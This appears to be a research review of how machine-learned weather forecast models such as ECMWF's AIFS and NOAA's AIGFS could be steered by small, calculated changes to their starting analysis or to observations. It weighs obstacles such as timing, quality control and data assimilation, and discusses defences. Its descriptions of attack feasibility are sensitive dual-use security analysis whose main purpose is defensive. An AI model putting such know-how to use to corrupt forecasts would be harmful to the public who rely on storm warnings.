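ECMWF has run its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) since 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). In July 2025 it added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts. Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026, and a third version was tentatively planned for the end of the year (ECMWF, 2026). The AIFS takes its initial conditions from the same operational analysis as the IFS. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* that the AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var", the data assimilation method used to produce that analysis.

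In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its learned models in December 2025. NOAA's *Change Log* describes the single-forecast version, AIGFS, as a GraphCast model fine-tuned (trained further) with inputs from GDAS, NOAA's own assimilation system. NOAA also has a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts, which it combines with the 31 forecasts of its physics-based ensemble. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the combination consistently beat either ensemble alone in early tests.

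The German and Canadian weather services also issue real-time forecasts from learned models, according to Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). Google runs WeatherNext 3, which produces a new ensemble of 64 forecasts every hour. The model takes both ECMWF analyses and recent satellite images as input (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*).

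*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that most current learned models still begin from an analysis. So falsified observations would have to get through a conventional assimilation system before they could change these models' forecasts.

### The size of the change

The evidence that a small change is enough is strong. It covers learned models of several designs as well as the physics-based model COAMPS.

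*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an example from FourCastNet, an early learned model from Nvidia. When random noise was added to the initial conditions, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast, though an average does not show how far the individual forecasts moved. A calculated change made the 24-hour forecast resemble the weather four days later more closely than the weather of the day it was meant to predict. The target was a false state of the whole globe, a more ambitious goal than changing the forecast for a single storm or city. But the experiment did not limit the size of the change, so it does not show that a small change could do the same.

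A modest change to the initial conditions also can't produce every outcome. For example, it can't make a model forecast a hurricane where the ingredients for one are missing, unless the model is badly wrong.

### Whether an outsider can calculate it

The calculation needs the model's weights, which are public for many models. ECMWF publishes those of both AIFS versions so that users can run them. For *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), researchers downloaded the AIFS weights and archived ECMWF analyses, then built a multi-year collection of forecasts. Their setup differed slightly from ECMWF's because they started from analyses on a quarter-degree grid, while ECMWF uses a finer one.

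Without the weights, an attacker would have to learn about the model from its forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues say this usually takes at least 1,000 trials, which would take 500 days with a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. The attacker could also train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts, but this would be slow too, since the attacker has no control over the inputs. Pangu-Weather's limited response to initial conditions optimized with GraphCast suggests that a change computed with a different model might only partly work.

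Timing is a bigger problem, because the optimized increments are specific to one date and calculating them requires the current analysis. ECMWF makes a global analysis every six hours. Rasp and colleagues explain that each analysis includes observations from up to three hours after its nominal time, and that production and publication take about three hours more. The newest public analysis is therefore between 6 and 12 hours old. By the time outsiders can download it, it is too late to alter the observations that went into it.

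An outsider would have to work from a prediction of the analysis instead. The difference between the prediction and the analysis is roughly the background error, which is 400 times as large as the biggest changes Imgrund and colleagues allowed. This difference may not matter much over a day or two. Xynthia's response was nearly linear at 36 hours, so a gradient computed from a slightly wrong starting state should still point in about the right direction. It probably matters more at five days, since the best increment for Storm Pedro changed as Doyle and Lloveras recomputed the gradient. None of these experiments computed a change from a predicted analysis and then applied it to the actual one.

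### Whether it takes hindsight

Someone who invents the target doesn't need to know the later weather, as the false landfalls of Fiona and Katrina demonstrate.

Hindsight did help when the aim was to hide a disaster, because Imgrund and colleagues could pick real disasters that GenCast had predicted correctly. Someone working in advance would have only the forecast to go on, and hiding a predicted storm does no harm if the storm never arrives. This makes concealment less reliable, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the model forecast a false storm.

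### Getting the change into the analysis

Imgrund et al. and Arif et al. both describe an attacker who falsifies measurements, but in their experiments they edited the ERA5 grid directly. This let them change millions of values independently, which is far more control than an attacker would have by falsifying observations.

A reading has to pass quality control before it can affect the grid. Imgrund and colleagues describe two main kinds of check, one against other readings nearby in space and time and one against the centre's best estimate. They argue that these checks can catch natural errors but not small, calculated ones. They are probably right, since the late Ethiopian temperature reports sometimes got through with errors of several degrees.

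But a reading that is close enough to the others to pass has little influence by itself. In simplified form, the assimilation system computes

**x**ₐ = **x**_b + **K**(**y** − *H*(**x**_b))

Here **x**ₐ is the analysis, **x**_b is the background and **y** is the set of observations. *H* converts the background into the readings that the instruments would give if the background were correct. The matrix **K** determines how much each difference between the actual and expected readings changes each grid value.

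For a single thermometer with the errors that ECMWF assumes, **K** is the weight of 0.36. If that thermometer's reading is false and nine others at the same place give genuine readings, the false reading's weight falls to about 0.08. With 49 genuine readings, it falls to about 0.02. This dilution fails when many readings share the same error and there are few others nearby, as in Ethiopia.

**K** also limits the shape of the change, because altering the readings by Δ**y** changes the analysis by exactly **K**Δ**y**. For example, if one instrument affects two neighbouring grid points equally, falsifying its readings can't warm one point while cooling the other. The real **K** spreads the effect of each reading over the surrounding area and across related variables, according to the centre's estimates of the errors. The optimized increments were not restricted to changes that **K** could produce.

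The limit on an increment's shape may give less protection than the number of grid values suggests, because a manipulator doesn't need one exact increment. Any achievable change that adds to a growing weather pattern would have some effect. Vonich and Hakim's heatwave increments worked nearly as well after heavy smoothing, and assimilation systems produce similarly broad changes.

Imgrund and colleagues argue that their experiment is realistic because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day and because they allowed only tiny, unbiased changes. This makes the amount of change plausible, but not its pattern. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that centres assimilate, but no single satellite measures every variable at every height, and others observe much of the same air. To settle this, researchers would have to pass altered observations through a copy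 of a real assimilation system in a closed test.

An intruder who could edit a centre's files would not need false observations. Arif and colleagues report that in 2014 attackers compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted its satellite images. But protecting files from intruders is ordinary computer security, and it would be needed even if forecasts were much less sensitive. The 2014 attack also interrupted the data, and an interruption is easier to notice than a subtle alteration.

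### After the first forecast

A false change that reached the analysis would then have to survive new observations. Suppose it starts at 1 K and would grow tenfold in two days, like the change that Isaksen and colleagues made over Japan. Between one six-hourly analysis and the next, it grows by a factor of about 1.33. If honest observations then remove 36% of it each time, the error left in the analysis after two days is

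1 K × (1.33 × 0.64)⁸ ≈ 0.28 K

Without those corrections it would be 10 K. The forecast that started from the altered analysis still has the full error, but each later forecast is closer to the truth. A user would see a predicted disaster appear in one forecast and fade over the next few.

To prevent this, the attacker would have to keep interfering until people acted on the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues accept that this complicates an attack, but they point out that the background carries the influence of earlier observations forward, which could help the attacker. No experiment has tested which effect is stronger.

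Ensembles offer less protection than one might expect, because their spread can't reveal an error that every member shares. According to *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026), AIFS ENS takes its starting states from the IFS ensemble. Those states are variations around one analysis, so a false change in that analysis would shift all of them. Imgrund and colleagues measured the effect of their attack on the median of five GenCast forecasts, all of which started from the altered state.

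### Other models and human forecasters

Running the IFS beside the AIFS should expose a change that exploits a fault in the AIFS, because the IFS should not respond in the same way and the two forecasts will disagree. It may not expose a change that grows through real weather processes, because both forecasts start from the same analysis and may go wrong together. The false track of Typhoon Chanthu, for example, appeared in both FuXi and the physics-based model WRF. A forecast from another centre is a more independent check because that centre makes its own analysis, though the centres use many of the same satellites.

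Models can also disagree for innocent reasons, as ECMWF found when it prepared a major upgrade of the IFS in 2026. The upgrade changed the analysis that the learned models start from. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran several models from the old and new analyses for two months. The IFS forecasts improved, while those from Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet stayed about as good as before. Forecasts from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the AIFS version then in use got worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

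The models that got worse had all been fine-tuned. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues explain that fine-tuning improves forecasts but makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it receives. ECMWF therefore also trained AIFS v2 on data from the new system, after which only a small loss of accuracy remained, in the Arctic. The upgrade was a broad, lasting change, unlike a targeted attack, but it shows that learned models can respond differently to the same legitimate change. Disagreement between them is therefore a reason to investigate rather than evidence of tampering.

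Imgrund and colleagues doubt that physics-based forecasts are an adequate defence. If a centre consults one only when the learned model predicts a disaster, nobody will look for a disaster that an attacker has hidden. When the two forecasts differ, the learned one may be right, since learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier. The first objection is weaker where centres run both kinds of model all the time, as ECMWF and NOAA do, because a storm missing from one forecast could still appear in the other.

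Human forecasters are the last check on a manipulated forecast. NOAA describes its learned models as a source of guidance for forecasters, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA launches 3 new AI-driven global forecasting models*. Forecasters might notice a storm that appears in only one model, or a forecast that changes abruptly from one run to the next. There seems to be no study of how often they would notice a steered forecast or what they would do about it.

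### Forecasting directly from observations

Some newer models take observations as input instead of an analysis. They do without a conventional assimilation system, but they still have to combine the observations, which they learn to do during training.

In Aardvark Weather, one network turns observations into a gridded analysis, another moves the analysis forward in time, and a third produces local forecasts (*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, 2026). *FuXiWeather2* (2026) keeps even more of the traditional design, because its assimilation network combines new observations with a six-hour forecast from the previous cycle, as a conventional centre does. ECMWF's GraphDOP departs furthest from that design, converting 12 hours of observations into an internal description of the atmosphere and predicting future observations from it, without any reanalysis in its training.

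GraphDOP is still a prototype. In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Its typical error in near-ground temperature started at 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS, and stayed lower until day 4. Higher up, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and then the IFS was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter. A near-real-time version now runs daily and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive.

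Models like these would weaken the main obstacle to manipulation. The software can compute the gradient of the forecast with respect to a single satellite reading, so an attacker would no longer have to work out how a separate assimilation system treats that reading. Imgrund and colleagues warn of this. The attacker would still control only some of the readings, and the network might give them little weight, but no published experiment seems to have measured how much these limits would protect the forecast.

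Quality control also changes. Burrows (2025) describes ECMWF's approach as using no fields from physics-based models, even to check the observations. That rules out the usual comparison with a physics-based background, though a centre could compare each reading with the learned model's own prediction. Boucher and colleagues list quality control among the unsolved problems for the daily prototype, along with the sudden loss of an instrument.

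WeatherNext 3 already takes in satellite images that have not passed through conventional assimilation. Google uses them because they are at least five hours newer than the latest analysis. The analysis still supplies the winds, temperatures and humidity at all heights.

### Sensitivity maps as a defence

Baño-Medina and colleagues want to use sensitivity maps to plan flights such as those of the Atmospheric River Reconnaissance campaign. These flights could also help protect forecasts against manipulation, because more independent measurements in a sensitive area reduce the weight of any false reading there.

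Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, made maps of this kind for individual observations. For a storm that hit Ireland on 8 November 2022, they traced the predicted surface pressure there back to satellite readings of water vapour. In the one-day forecast, the most influential readings lay just west of Ireland, where the storm was. In the two- and three-day forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic. A forecasting centre could check the most influential readings with particular care.

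But each map applies to one forecast quantity on one date, and a defender doesn't know which town or storm an attacker has chosen. The map also includes any sensitivities that are physically wrong. A defender still needs to know about those, but they could lead forecasters to send an aircraft to measure air that has no real influence on the storm.

Laloyaux and colleagues also calculated whether each observation had helped or harmed a forecast. In simplified form, the effect of observation *i* on the squared forecast error is

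(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *g*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the reading, *p*ᵢ is GraphDOP's earlier prediction of it, and *g*ᵢ is the average rate at which the error changes with that reading. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 K above the prediction, and each extra kelvin lowers the error by 0.3. The effect is −0.6, so the reading helped. They suggest using such scores for automatic quality control, but they have not tried it.

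The method has to compare the forecast with what happened next, so it can't prevent a false reading from spoiling the first forecast. It is better suited to finding a source whose readings repeatedly make forecasts worse. Even then, a bad score may come from an error in the model rather than in the readings. For example, GraphDOP is a few tenths of a kelvin too cold over northern Canada, so readings colder than its prediction reinforce that bias and tend to score badly, even if they are accurate. Two channels of one satellite instrument also increased the error on average, probably because they mix signals from the ground and the air in a way that is hard for the network to interpret.

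### Comparing models and checking the analysis

Comparing models can expose changes that suit only one of them. Vonich and Hakim's gate does this in research by accepting a change only if it also helps Pangu-Weather. A centre could run several models from the same analysis every day and look for a storm that only one of them predicts. However, the models may share faults that they learned from ERA5, and the comparison can't expose a change that they all respond to correctly.

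ECMWF used to run four outside models in real time, but it stopped in May 2026 because they were out of date and some had got worse with the new analysis. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point to the growing number of learned models at other centres as a replacement. These should be more useful for security if they start from different analyses. In June 2026 the US National Weather Service began to publish accuracy scores for NOAA's learned models (Levit, 2026, *Service Change Notice 26-60*). Such scores can reveal a lasting problem, but probably not a single altered forecast.

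A centre can also examine the analysis itself. A more sensitive test than Imgrund and colleagues' check on the total noise would measure how far the latest correction to the background moves a particular forecast. In the earlier example of a million values, each worth 0.01 °C per unit, a calculated change of 0.002 units in each moved a city's temperature forecast by 20 °C. Suppose the ordinary corrections are 400 times as large, or 0.8 units, but have random signs. Their typical effect is

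√1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 8 °C

The calculated change is tiny compared with the ordinary corrections, but its effect on the forecast is two and a half times as large as theirs. It is much easier to see when measured by that effect than by its size.

Such an alarm would still be hard to act on. Ordinary corrections would produce an effect of at least 20 °C in either direction about 1.2% of the time, so a centre that watched 1,000 cities would get about 12 false alarms from every analysis. Real corrections are also not random, because errors in neighbouring places are related, and an accurate but unexpected observation over the ocean can rightly change the forecast for a whole coast.

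Rejecting every unusual correction would make forecasts worse. Laloyaux and colleagues found that observations far from the model's prediction tend to have the largest effects, both good and bad, although the effect shrinks for the most extreme differences. The most suspicious-looking reading may be the first sign of a storm that the model has missed. When a reading raises an alarm, a centre would do better to look for independent measurements of the same air than to discard the reading automatically.
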